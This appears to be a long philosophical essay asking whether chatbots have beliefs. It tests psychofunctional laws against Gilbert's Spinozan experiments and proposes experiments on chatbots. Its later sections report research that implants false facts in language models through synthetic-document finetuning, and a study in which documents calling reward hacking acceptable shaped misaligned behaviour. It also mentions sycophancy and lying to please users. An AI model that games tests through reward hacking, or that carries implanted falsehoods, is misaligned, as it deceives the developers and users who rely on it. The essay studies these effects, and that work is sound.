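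Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to belief in language models may be that small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour. They consider a similar reply, that each session might contain a separate agent. An agent playing chess on Tuesday would want to win and have no interest in the poem that another agent wrote on Monday. This view allows for short-lived beliefs but rules out any test that runs across sessions.

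An experimenter doesn't have to decide beforehand whether an attitude would belong to the model's weights, the conversation thread or the character, because she can test each one. She can test the weights by retraining the model and asking her question in a fresh conversation. She can test the thread by changing something within a conversation. She can test the character by asking for a different one in the same conversation and checking whether the attitude persists.

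### Must a believer be able to change its mind?

The philosopher Grace Helton has an argument that seems to rule out the weights altogether. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, she has two premises:

1. You believe something only if you ought to change that belief when you meet strong evidence against it.
2. You ought to do something only if you are able to do it.

It follows that you believe something only if you can change your mind about it. A chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it, so one might conclude that it can't change its mind and has no beliefs.

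Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models also learn within a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a user who wants to know Marie Curie's nationality can first give the model the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi. Models often answer better after a few examples like these. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Xie and colleagues, who compared GPT-2 with an ideal Bayesian, a reasoner who adjusts its confidence exactly as probability theory requires. GPT-2 improved with more examples much as such a reasoner would. The model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, but people also forget things.

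The reply shows that a conversation can change what a model does, but the Curie example doesn't show much more than that. Einstein's nationality is no evidence about Curie's, so the examples mostly indicate what kind of answer the user wants. A better example would be a model that gives a wrong answer, reads a reliable document that contradicts it, and then answers correctly. The comparison with forgetting also slightly understates the difference between Ana and a chatbot. Ana forgets some of what people tell her, while a chatbot without saved notes loses each conversation entirely.

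Goldstein and Levinstein concede that, given Helton's premises, a model might have occurrent beliefs, which change during a conversation, but no standing beliefs. The representations stored in its weights would then guide its behavior without being beliefs.

Helton's requirement also differs from the psychofunctional one, because she asks whether a believer can respond to evidence as it should, while the belief profile describes how people do respond, rationally or not. A model that always updated like an ideal Bayesian would easily meet Helton's condition but would violate the psychological law that people revise their beliefs to relieve discomfort. The evidence from GPT-2 therefore counts against Helton's argument, but if it held generally, it would support the sceptic's second premise.

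### Measuring a chatbot's attitude

The simplest measure is the chatbot's answer. An experimenter can ask whether Madrid is the capital of Spain, or how likely this is on a scale from 0 to 100. She should ask many times and in several wordings, because answers vary between runs.

Token probabilities are more sensitive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" a probability of 0.06, and spreads the rest over other words. Counting only those two answers, its support for Madrid is:

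0.90 / (0.90 + 0.06) ≈ 0.94

After an argument for Barcelona, the probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.30, so the support drops to about 0.67. The most likely answer is still "Yes", so an experimenter who looked only at that answer would miss the change. But these numbers are probabilities of words, and a model can give "Yes" a high probability because "Yes" often follows questions of that form, whatever the question is about.

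Researchers can also look inside the network with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict something from the network's activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

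An accurate probe can still mislead, because it might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself, even if the network never did. To check, researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads a black square as white, then see whether the network's next move changes to fit the edited board. In the Othello experiment it did, which is good evidence that the network was using a representation of the board. Psychofunctionalists need evidence like this because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory requires a believer to have a mental representation as well as follow the laws.

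But they need more than this, because belief isn't the only attitude that involves a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a believer might have to mark some contents as true and use the mark in deciding what to say. Some researchers claim to have found that language models internally distinguish true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that these studies are flawed, so a probe meant to detect belief needs more checking than one that detects Othello pieces.

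The remaining measure is later behaviour. An experimenter can set a task that depends on the claim without mentioning it, such as planning a train journey to the Spanish capital. Programs that write code offer many chances for such tests. If a program has apparently accepted that the fault is in a certain file, the experimenter can watch which file it opens next. This behaviour is harder to fake than polite agreement, but it also depends on the program's goals. Goldstein and Levinstein note that these goals come from a mixture of training, company instructions and the user's request.

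Discomfort is the hardest part of the profile to measure. A chatbot can write "I find this troubling" without being in any state like the one Ana is in when someone contradicts her. A functionalist would look for a state that conflict causes, that pushes the model to remove the conflict, and that stops once the conflict is gone. If researchers found a candidate with a probe, they could suppress it and see whether the model still defended its earlier answer. Someone who thinks dissonance has to feel bad would also want evidence that the model feels bad, and there is no agreed way to get that evidence.

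### When a human pattern is misleading

Models learn from text that people wrote, and much of it shows people refusing to back down, making excuses and attacking whoever contradicts them. Some of it describes the psychologists' own experiments. A chatbot could therefore produce the expected result by imitating those texts. New materials help, because the training text can't describe an experiment that nobody has run before. Asking the model to predict what a person would do also helps. If its own responses closely follow its predictions, even when the predictions are wrong about people, it is probably imitating how it predicts people would behave.

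Imitation might not count against a model having beliefs if it went deep enough. The psychofunctional definition doesn't depend on how a system came to follow the laws, and a model might learn to reproduce human writing by acquiring states that work as human beliefs do. The worry is that the copying is shallow, so that the model writes what a stubborn person would write but no single state is responsible for the stubbornness. Editing the model's activations can help to distinguish deep from shallow imitation, which is usually impossible from its answers alone.

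Words already in the context window can also distort the results. A page praising Barcelona will probably make further praise of Barcelona more likely, whoever wrote the page and whether or not the model accepts any of it. An experimenter can estimate this effect by giving another copy of the model the same words from a different source. She can also ask her final question in a form that shares little vocabulary with the earlier text.

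Fine-tuning can make a chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. A chatbot that says "You're right, I apologise" may be polite without having changed its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a similar possibility when they discuss unstable answers. A model might have the constant goal of pleasing the user, in which case its shifting statements would be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. Comparing the chatbot with its base model, or attributing the claim to someone other than the user, should reduce the effect. Fine-tuning can also bias answers in the opposite direction, if developers have trained a model to stand firm on certain topics.

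### What the laws predict

Each law leads to separate predictions for training and for conversation. The table covers the six laws from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's closing list, along with inferential promiscuity and fragmentation, which are also part of their account of belief.

| Generalisation | In training | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People accept what they understand automatically | For: texts that state a claim and call it false still make the model treat it as true. Against: the model learns that the claim is false. | For: a claim that the user has marked as false still affects later answers, especially when the model can't reason first. Against: the warning removes the effect at once. |
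| Contrary evidence causes discomfort | For: contradicting texts produce a distinctive internal state that drives the model to resolve the conflict. Against: they have the same effect as any other surprising text. | For: contradiction produces such a state, and suppressing it makes the model less defensive. Against: the model writes upset words, but no such state affects what it does. |
| People revise beliefs to relieve discomfort | For: the model learns to distrust the source when that is the easier change, even if the evidence is good. Against: the change depends on the quality of the evidence. | For: the model attacks the source or makes excuses, and does so less once it has another way out. Against: it follows the evidence, or just follows the user. |
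| Beliefs strengthen when left alone | For: after training on unrelated texts, an old claim is harder to overturn. Against: it is no harder, or the model has begun to lose it. | For: a claim is harder to overturn after a long stretch of unrelated talk. Against: its influence stays the same or fades. |
| Repetition strengthens beliefs | For: extra copies from one source raise confidence, though they add no evidence. Against: confidence depends only on how many independent sources there are. | For: hearing a claim again makes the model rate it as truer. Against: the rating stays the same or falls. |
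| Use makes beliefs more accessible | For: claims the model has often used come up more readily, even when it is no surer of them. Against: readiness never differs from confidence. | For: after using a claim, the model brings it into new tasks unprompted. Against: it does so only when the tasks share the same words. |
| Any belief can combine with any other relevant one | For: the model draws conclusions from claims that it learned in unrelated texts. Against: it can repeat each claim but can't combine them. | For: the model combines a new claim from the user with what it learned in training. Against: it uses the claim only to answer direct questions about it. |
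| People store beliefs in separate groups | For: two inconsistent claims both survive, and the topic determines which one the model uses. Against: learning one removes the other. | For: the model relies on a claim in one task and on its opposite in the next, until a question brings them together. Against: it notices the conflict immediately. |

An effect of repetition in training would be weak evidence that a model has a human kind of belief, because almost any system that learns from examples will learn a sentence better after seeing it a hundred times. A state that plays the role of discomfort would be much stronger evidence, because a system could learn well without one.

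The law about time needs some interpretation before anyone can test it, because nothing happens in an idle model. Its weights will be the same next year, however firmly it says "Madrid" now. The table uses unrelated text in place of time, on the assumption that what matters in people is what happens in the mind between encounters. A sceptic could reject this substitution and conclude that the law does not hold for chatbots.

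### Three versions of one essay

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a chatbot revises its attitudes as people do under dissonance. Psychologists expect someone who freely agrees to argue against her own view to move towards the essay's conclusion more than someone who had no choice. The experimenter asks a model how strongly it supports closing a city centre to cars, from 0 to 100, and in each version its average answer is 40. The conversation then contains an essay in favour of the closure, and she asks again. All the numbers here are invented:

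| Source of the essay | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model "chose" to write it | 40 | 62 | +22 |
| The user told the model to write it | 40 | 54 | +14 |
| Someone else supplied it | 40 | 50 | +10 |

The essay has to be word for word the same in all three versions, because otherwise a better argument might explain a bigger change. This is practically impossible with people, but an experimenter can let a chatbot write one essay and then build the other two conversations around it. In one, she puts the essay in the model's own turn, after an order to write it. In the other, she puts it in the user's message and attributes it to a stranger. Because the model's weights are the same throughout, she is in effect comparing identical copies of one participant.

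The 10-point change in the last row comes from reading the essay, through its arguments or carry-over from its words. Having the essay appear as the model's own work adds 4 points (14 − 10). Being offered a choice adds another 8 (22 − 14), which is the number that matters for dissonance. If the model had moved 22 points in every version, the experimenter would have no reason to think choice made a difference.

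She would also need to know that the 8 points aren't noise. If she ran each version 100 times and the changes had a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be:

√(15²/100 + 15²/100) ≈ 2.1

A gap of 8 is nearly four times that, so chance would be a poor explanation.

Trained manners might be a better explanation. A user who offers a choice of essays sounds friendlier than one who gives an order, and the model may be answering politely in return. The experimenter could offer a choice about something irrelevant, such as the essay's title, while still ordering the model to support the closure. If that also added 8 points, the friendly tone would probably be responsible. To check for copying, she could show the model a conversation in which a different assistant chose to write the essay, and ask what that assistant would now say. An answer near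 62 would suggest that the model has learned how people, or characters like them, are supposed to behave. That would make the original result less impressive, though it wouldn't prove that the model was only reproducing what it had learned when it answered for itself.

Finally, she could open a new conversation, with no saved notes, and ask about the city centre again. The average answer would be 40, because the weights have not changed. If the 8 points did come from something like dissonance, the belief that changed belonged to the thread or the character rather than to the weights.

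## Automatic acceptance in people

The first law on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's list is that people acquire beliefs "ballistically and automatically". A process is automatic if it starts without a decision, and ballistic if nobody can stop it once it has started. A woman who turns towards her office out of habit on a Sunday does so automatically but not ballistically, because she can notice her mistake and turn back. A sneeze is automatic and, past a certain point, also ballistic.

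Once a person has understood a claim, neither effort nor distraction can stop them from accepting it. In *Thinking is Believing*, Mandelbaum (2014) defends an especially strong version of this view, on which human psychology makes it impossible to have a proposition in mind without immediately believing it, whether it came from a newspaper, a friend or one's own imagination. He remarks that a brick to the head could interrupt a person's deliberations but not her acceptance.

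Mandelbaum claims that thinking of a proposition raises a person's confidence in it at least to the level that would normally affect what she does, given the right desires. He leaves it to experimenters to find out how high that level is. Confidence too weak to influence anything wouldn't satisfy this claim, so the theory isn't true by definition.

### Gullible, quick or undecided

If Mandelbaum is right, ballistic acceptance happens to everybody, not just to gullible people. Even a suspicious detective would believe a suspect's alibi for a moment before rejecting it. A gullible person also trusts people she shouldn't and keeps the false beliefs she gets from them. Mandelbaum considers a "gullibility heuristic" too, a rule of thumb by which people accept whatever they come across. People can usually drop a rule of thumb when it doesn't suit the occasion, such as when they are listening to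 a known liar, but they couldn't drop ballistic acceptance, because it would be a reflex.

A very quick judgment can look like ballistic acceptance to an observer. Ana might be told that it is raining, glance at the wet window and believe it, all within half a second. She still understood the claim before she judged it, and a sudden noise between the two steps could have left her with no opinion.

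Mandelbaum thinks people cannot consider a thought without believing it at first, even when they seem neutral. A juror, for example, may seem to spend days considering whether the defendant is guilty before she makes up her mind. On Mandelbaum's view, she acquired a belief by thinking of the question, and the most she can do is undo it.

### Two ways to run a library

Psychologists and philosophers name the two main theories after Descartes and Spinoza, although Mandelbaum allows that Descartes himself may not have held the Cartesian theory. On the Cartesian theory, a person first understands a claim and then accepts it, rejects it or suspends judgment. Accepting and rejecting are the same kind of mental work. On the Spinozan theory, a person accepts a claim in the course of understanding it, and rejecting it is a separate step that the person may not take. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive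 Science, which cites Mandelbaum and a newer defence of the Spinozan theory by Pion, Schwartz and Mandelbaum, adds that a Spinozan mind can accept several claims at once without attending to them, but rejects them one at a time, using attention and working memory.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the two theories to two libraries. In the Cartesian library, the staff put a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on everything else. In the Spinozan library, they tag only the fiction, which saves a lot of work because most of the books are non-fiction. When a new novel arrives and nobody has had time to read it, it has no tag in either library. A Cartesian librarian says she doesn't know what it is, while a Spinozan librarian takes it for non-fiction.

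Once the staff have read the novel, both librarians will classify it correctly. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter has to interrupt people after they have understood a claim and before they have finished dealing with it:

| What the interrupted person has understood | Cartesian theory | Spinozan theory |
|---|---|---|
| A true claim | She may be left with no view | She believes it, as she would have anyway |
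| A false claim | She may be left with no view | She believes it, because she never got as far as rejecting it |

A Cartesian expects interruption to impair people's judgments of true and false claims equally, while a Spinozan expects it to impair only their judgments of false ones.

### Invented words and insincere smiles

Gilbert and colleagues tested this on 35 students who thought they were learning words of the Hopi language. Each student read 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which "twyrin" and the other words presented as Hopi were nonsense. Each statement stayed on the screen for eight seconds. After a pause of two or ten seconds, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared, and on some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later. The student had to press a button as soon as she heard the tone. At the end, she classified each statement as true, false, one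 she had received no information about, or one she had never seen.

| Statement and answer | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the student called it true | 55% | 58% |
| True, and the student called it false | 22% | 17% |
| False, and the student called it false | 55% | 35% |
| False, and the student called it true | 21% | 33% |

The tone made little difference to answers about true statements, but it cut correct answers about false ones by 20 percentage points, which is the Spinozan pattern. The share of false statements that students called true rose by only 12 points, though. The other 8 points went to "no information" and "never seen", the answers a Cartesian would expect from people who had lost track of the label.

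The 33 per cent also comes from only about 70 answers, because each student saw just two false statements with an interruption. The rise from 21 to 33 per cent had a p value of 0.067, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in fifteen. Psychologists usually require one in twenty or less. The evidence for the fall in correct answers was stronger.

Gilbert and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that the interrupted students were only guessing and tended to guess "true". First, the final test included some new statements, and when students wrongly claimed to remember the label on one, they said "false" more often than "true". Second, people who are guessing should hesitate, but students who called a false statement true took no longer to answer if they had been interrupted. The second reason isn't decisive, because people can guess quickly.

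Even if the students accepted the statements, they may have chosen to. They had at least ten seconds with each one before the tone, and they could sensibly have assumed that an item in a vocabulary lesson was correct until someone said otherwise. Gilbert and colleagues saw this problem and designed a second experiment to find out whether people could start from disbelief if warned.

In this experiment, 20 women watched videos of 16 smiling men. The experimenters told them they had put some of the men in a good mood beforehand and others in a sad one, so some smiles were sincere and others false. The word "true" or "false" appeared either before or after each face, and on some trials the women were interrupted by a tone that they had to judge as high or low. Later they saw some of the faces again and had to say whether each smile was true or false. Among the 18 women whose data the experimenters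 kept, the interruption reduced correct answers about false smiles from 65 to 35 per cent. Correct answers about true smiles went from 60 to 65 per cent, not a reliable change. Showing the word before the face instead of after it made no detectable difference.

That last result is the best evidence in the paper that people can't choose to withhold belief. But each woman saw only one interrupted false smile with a warning in advance, so the result depends on 18 answers. With so few, the experimenters could have missed a large effect of the warning. The women also had only two answers to choose from. After an interruption, they called about 65 per cent of the false smiles true and exactly the same percentage of the true ones, so they apparently retained nothing about which was which. A Cartesian would say that they were guessing, and that people who have to guess whether a smiling man is happy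 will probably say he is.

### Prison sentences

The experiments in Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone's *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993) avoid part of this problem, because they measured what people did with false information. In two of them, people read about a criminal defendant and recommended a sentence. In the third, they read about a college student and said how much they liked the student. Some readers had a second task or were under time pressure, which made them more likely to believe the false information.

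Yudkowsky's essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (2007) gives figures for one of the sentencing experiments. People read crime reports containing statements labeled false, which either excused the crime or made it sound worse. Strings of numbers crawled past as they read. Those who had to watch for the number 5 recommended an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it sound worse. Those who could ignore the numbers recommended 6.03 years when the statements excused the crime and 7.03 when they made it sound worse.

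A difference of several years in prison is a bigger effect than a few wrong answers in a vocabulary test, and it is closer to what Mandelbaum means by belief, since the false statements influenced a decision. It still isn't clear that readers first believed each statement and then failed to reject it. Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020), in *Is justice blind or myopic?*, consider another explanation, which they call meta-cognitive myopia: people are generally insensitive to the quality of the information they are given. A busy reader might use all the details in a crime report and neglect the labels marking which ones are false. That would produce the same prison sentences without any reflex that turns understanding into belief.

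### Mandelbaum's wider case

Mandelbaum relies on the Hopi experiment too, but he argues that the Spinozan theory also explains findings from quite different parts of psychology. One concerns false feedback. Lee Ross and colleagues gave people 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the real note from each pair. They told some people that they had got 24 right and others that they had got 7 right. They then explained that they had made up these scores in advance. People given the high score still thought that they were better than average at the task, and people given the low score still thought that they were worse.

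This could just mean that beliefs are hard to shift, so Mandelbaum puts more weight on a version by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, who told people before they started that the feedback would be false. The feedback still influenced their opinion of themselves. If people could hear a claim without believing it, they should have been able to do so easily here.

The result is harder for Cartesians to explain, but they have an answer. Someone who repeatedly hears that she is right may think of reasons why she would be good at the task, such as her experience reading letters from unhappy friends. She can later dismiss the feedback but keep the reasons, which nobody told her were false. A Spinozan explanation is simpler, but the experiment doesn't rule out the Cartesian one.

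Mandelbaum also cites Eric Knowles and Christopher Condon's study of people who tend to answer "yes" to personality questions regardless of their content. These people answered faster than everyone else. In a related experiment, people who had to pick out the piano notes in background music said "yes" more often than people who only heard the music. Spinozans expect both results, because saying "no" requires the extra step of rejection. But these answers are less closely tied to belief, since a bored person may tick "yes" beside "I enjoy parties" just to finish, without forming an opinion about whether she enjoys them.

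There is also an evolutionary argument for the theory. Animals have to act on what they see, and one that checked every sight before believing it wouldn't survive for long. Gilbert and colleagues point out that motorists on a desert road react to a mirage before they recognise it as one. If the ability to understand speech grew out of the ability to perceive, people might also believe sentences before checking them. This makes the theory less strange, but it can't show that the theory is true, because language might have brought a new ability to consider things that aren't there.

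Mandelbaum aims only to show that the theory is plausible enough to deserve further investigation, and he achieves this by bringing many findings under one explanation.

### Informative falsehoods

Someone who learns that "A twyrin is a doctor" is false learns almost nothing, because a twyrin could still be a baker, a cloud or a fox. She can remember the falsehood only by storing the statement with a note that it is false, and an interruption can easily destroy the note. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this explained Gilbert's results. But many statements are informative when false. Most people own a television, so hearing that George does not own one suggests that he is a little unusual, perhaps bookish. A person could store that impression directly, without a note.

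Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students a series of faces, each with a statement about the person and a label saying whether it was true. They had chosen the statements by asking other people how much each would tell them about a stranger if true and if false. When a falsehood was uninformative, like the claim that someone drinks tea for breakfast, a distracting tone led students to remember it as true, as Gilbert had found. The tone had no such effect when the falsehood was informative. The difference between the two kinds of statement was statistically strong (p = 0.005 when the researchers compared students).

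This is serious evidence against the idea that people always find falsehoods harder to hold on to than truths, but weaker evidence that they never believed the informative falsehoods. The statement and its label were on the screen together for four seconds before the tone sounded, so a Spinozan can say that students accepted each statement and had already rejected the informative falsehoods by the time the tone came. She then has to admit that rejection is sometimes fast and easy. She also needs some way to detect the brief acceptance that comes before it, or no result of this kind could count against her.

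A second experiment by Hasson and colleagues looked for signs of belief within moments of reading. Sixteen students read statements such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then had to decide, as fast as possible, whether a string of letters was a word. In this case the string might be "optimist". People recognise a word faster when something has just brought it to mind. If they automatically believe what they read, "optimist" should come equally fast whether they know the statement is true or haven't yet heard. It didn't:

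| What students knew about the statement | Average time to recognise the related word |
|---|---|
| It was true | 626 milliseconds |
| They would find out later | 698 milliseconds |
| It was false | 721 milliseconds |

Hasson and colleagues conclude that people don't treat a statement of unknown truth as if they believed it. A Spinozan could answer that belief comes in degrees, and that hearing "true" strengthened a belief the students already had. The experiment can't rule this out, because it had no unrelated statement for comparison. If students had taken 800 milliseconds to respond to "optimist" after a sentence about furniture, the 698 milliseconds they took after a statement of unknown truth would suggest partial belief, whereas the same time after both would suggest no belief.

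The same experiment also raises a difficulty for the critics. If people store an informative falsehood as what its falsity implies, students should have recognised "pessimist" faster after learning that the statement about optimism was false, but they did not. Hasson and colleagues suggest that people first form a vague overall impression rather than a specific thought. This is possible, but it is a new guess that needs its own test.

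### A sentence one knows to be false

Gilbert and colleagues chose nonsense words because they wanted students to judge each statement by its label, and nobody could do that with a claim they already had views about, such as that pelicans are mammals. As Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann note, most of the evidence for the Spinozan model comes from experiments on fictitious facts. But Mandelbaum holds that people form beliefs without first consulting what they already believe, and an experiment can't test that if its participants have no relevant beliefs to consult.

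When Ana reads "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", Cartesians and Spinozans both expect her to say that it is false. On the Cartesian theory, she understands the sentence, compares it with what she knows and rejects it. On the Spinozan theory, she believes for a moment that the capital is Barcelona, while continuing to believe that it is Madrid. Mandelbaum accepts this consequence and expects people to believe many contradictions. He explains that people don't assert these contradictions because what they assert depends on what they consciously endorse, and Ana doesn't endorse the claim about Barcelona.

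The closest thing to a test is a third experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, in which 30 students learned 20 facts about an imaginary animal, the glark. They saw each fact three times, so when they later read that glarks have brown fur, they could have known that the fur is white. Sometimes the experimenters asked them to judge whether a sentence was true, and sometimes only to read it as fast as they could, then judge it about ten seconds later. Students correctly judged 83.1 per cent of false sentences that they hadn't seen before in the test, but only 75.5 per cent of those they had just speed-read. For true sentences, speed-reading raised accuracy from 91.6 to 95.9 per cent.

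So reading a falsehood seems to have misled people somewhat even when they had learned the truth. The effect was modest, since they still rejected three quarters of these sentences. Familiarity could also explain it, because a sentence read ten seconds ago feels familiar, and people tend to take familiar statements for true ones. Against this, Gilbert and colleagues found that judging a false sentence once made students better at judging it again, although it must have been just as familiar. But those students, unlike the speed-readers, could remember an earlier answer.

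Ana also knows far more about Madrid than any student knew about glarks. She has known for years that it is the capital, and she can connect that fact with maps, football and the Spanish government. If she believed the sentence about Barcelona for a fifth of a second, the belief would have to affect her reasoning or actions in a way that a mere thought doesn't. An experimenter would need to catch her starting to draw a conclusion from Barcelona being the capital, or to reach for the wrong train ticket, before she could reject the sentence. The glark experiment measured an answer ten seconds later, which is too late to show this.

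Imagination is an even harder case for Mandelbaum's theory, which holds that people automatically believe whatever comes to mind. When Ana imagines a tiger in her kitchen, she stays in her chair. Perhaps she rejects the thought before she can act on it. But Spinozans hold that rejection takes effort and often fails when people are busy, so distracted daydreamers should jump out of their chairs more often than they do. A Spinozan might reply that Ana's other beliefs about the kitchen are strong enough to keep her seated. That may be right, but then her belief in the tiger has almost none of the effects that distinguish a belief from a daydream.

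### How much of the law holds

The experiments give fair support to a limited generalisation. People who read a new claim are more likely to treat it as true later if they can't check it against anything they know and are distracted as they learn that it is false. Hasson and colleagues, who doubt the Spinozan theory, also found this effect, and the prison-sentence results suggest that it can influence decisions.

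There is less evidence that acceptance is automatic. In the suicide-note and smile experiments, warnings apparently didn't stop information from influencing people, as one would expect if people accept information without first deciding to. But the smile experiment was very small, and there might be other reasons why people keep using information they were warned about.

These experiments did not show that acceptance is ballistic. To show that, researchers would have to interrupt people at various moments just after they understood a claim and find that they always accepted it. In the Hopi experiment, the tone came more than ten seconds after the statement first appeared. The universal claim that people believe every proposition they think of goes even further beyond the evidence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are more cautious in the body of their paper than in their closing list, saying in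 the body only that there is "some reason to think" people acquire beliefs automatically, even when they don't consciously endorse them.

A psychofunctionalist who wants to define belief by established laws should therefore use a weaker law, such as that people accept claims more easily than they reject them. It would be unfair to demand ballistic acceptance from a chatbot before granting that it has beliefs, because psychologists haven't found it in people.

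## Do chatbots accept what they read automatically?

The claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain can appear in a chatbot's training texts or in a conversation with it. In either case, Gilbert's experiments raise the question of whether the claim still has an effect when it is labeled false.

### How an update works

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The capital of Spain is Barcelona". After the first five words, the model gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.95 and "Barcelona" a probability of 0.001. (These numbers are invented, and each city counts as one token.) The training program then does the following:

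1. It checks which token really comes next in the text and calculates a penalty, the loss: L = −ln P(Barcelona) = −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9.
2. It works out, for every weight w in the network, how much a tiny increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss. This set of slopes is the gradient.
3. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.
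4. The next time the model meets those five words, "Barcelona" is slightly more probable. If its probability is now 0.002, the loss has fallen to about 6.2.

This procedure never checks whether the text is true. The program compares the model's prediction with the text and makes the word in the text more probable, even if that word is wrong. A surprising word produces a larger correction in the model, whereas a surprising claim makes Ana more suspicious. Before the model computes probabilities, it gives every possible token a score, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score of "Barcelona" is P(Barcelona) − 1. That is −0.999 here, but it would be only −0.05 if the model already gave "Barcelona" a probability of 0.95.

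A training update only makes some words more probable after certain other words. It looks like acceptance without a decision, since the model has no opportunity to refuse it. But a model could learn to continue a novel set in an imaginary Spain and still answer "Madrid" when a tourist asks for Spain's capital. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on a false text changes more than the model's ability to continue that text.

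### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give models false beliefs by "synthetic document finetuning". They described in detail a world in which a false claim is true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). A language model wrote 40,000 documents from that world, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false claims.

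They measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- **Generality:** the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps the claim when someone tells it to examine its beliefs or argues against it.
- **Internal representation:** a probe that separates true statements from false ones classifies the claim as true.

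Most of the claims did well on all three, but those that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, did not. The probes usually classified the new claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between the model's activations for implanted falsehoods and for truths. They found one for most of the falsehoods, but not for invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, nor for three of the five dated before then. These differences didn't prove disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up on that.

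Extra thinking time made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning before answering. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one response, it noted that 350°F was common advice and still settled on 450°F. The claim was already in the weights when the reasoning began, so this is more like asking Ana to reconsider Madrid than like catching her when she first hears about Barcelona. That weakens the support for a Spinozan, who might say that the model had accepted the claim and failed to reject it.

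Mandelbaum also requires a belief to be strong enough to influence action, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. The models also played a card game, Guess the Capital, in which a fixed rule converted factual answers into a choice of card. In the game, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. Anyone judging by the direct answers alone would have greatly overestimated how much the false training affected decisions.

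In practical tasks, Slocum and colleagues' models used the false claims they were trained on, perhaps partly because the training documents were varied. When the researchers used the same number of documents but made them more alike, the models' answers to direct questions about the claims hardly changed, but the models used the claims much less in other settings.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a different gap, between what a model says about reward hacking and how learning to do it affects the model's behavior. Reward hacking means passing a programming test by a trick, such as ending the program before the test can run. Models that learn to do this in training can start behaving badly in unrelated situations too. They first trained a model on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find faults. The model then spoke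 well of it, even in debate. If it took reward hacking to be harmless, learning the tricks shouldn't have made it behave worse elsewhere. But after learning them, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, while models that hadn't read the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

This finding is a reason for caution about tests of belief that rely on what a model says, but it is less clearly evidence that the model failed to accept what it read. The documents recommended an attitude towards a practice, and many people who sincerely call something harmless still feel guilty about doing it. Jose and Stastny also found that documents could steer later learning when they created a new association rather than overriding an old one.

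### Documents that say they are false

Slocum and colleagues came closest to Gilbert's design when they added warnings to the training texts. They removed the warnings before testing the model.

| What they added to the training texts | Effect on the implanted claims |
|---|---|
| A line saying the document was there to make models believe something false | Weakened only the most blatant falsehoods |
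| The same line, plus a list of which parts were false | Weakened only the most blatant falsehoods |
| A line calling it a fake document from "Makebelievistan" | Weakened only the most blatant falsehoods |
| In training chats, an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true | The model did not take on the claims |

When the researchers asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised the warnings and labelled the documents false. After training on them, it still asserted the plausible claims as true. A Spinozan would predict this. The result is in one respect more striking than Gilbert's, because his students made errors mainly when a tone interrupted them, and nothing interrupted the model.

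The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Gilbert's students read one short statement and one word about its truth. Slocum's documents were about 500 tokens long, and most of that text asserted or supported the claim, under a brief warning. Since training adjusts the weights to predict every token, most of the updates came from that text. A closer copy of Gilbert's experiment would use single sentences, each labeled "true" or "false", and compare the effects of the two labels.

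The last row of the table is a problem for the strong Spinozan view. Those chats also spelled out the false claims, and the model had to understand them to play along. Mandelbaum thinks that understanding a claim is enough for believing it, even when we merely imagine it. If so, the pretence should have implanted the claims too. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the updates changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction to pretend was less effective at the top of a document than in a chat, so the format of the text matters as well as its meaning.

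Some models handle negation badly, which might lead them to overlook a warning. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested a probe on statements about which country a city is in. In the base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe sorted negated statements the wrong way round. It apparently detected whether the city and country belonged together, and ignored the "not". After the models' first stage of fine-tuning, the probe sorted the statements correctly. Poor handling of negation probably doesn't explain Slocum's result, because the Llama model in that study had already been fine-tuned, and other base models judged negated statements perfectly.

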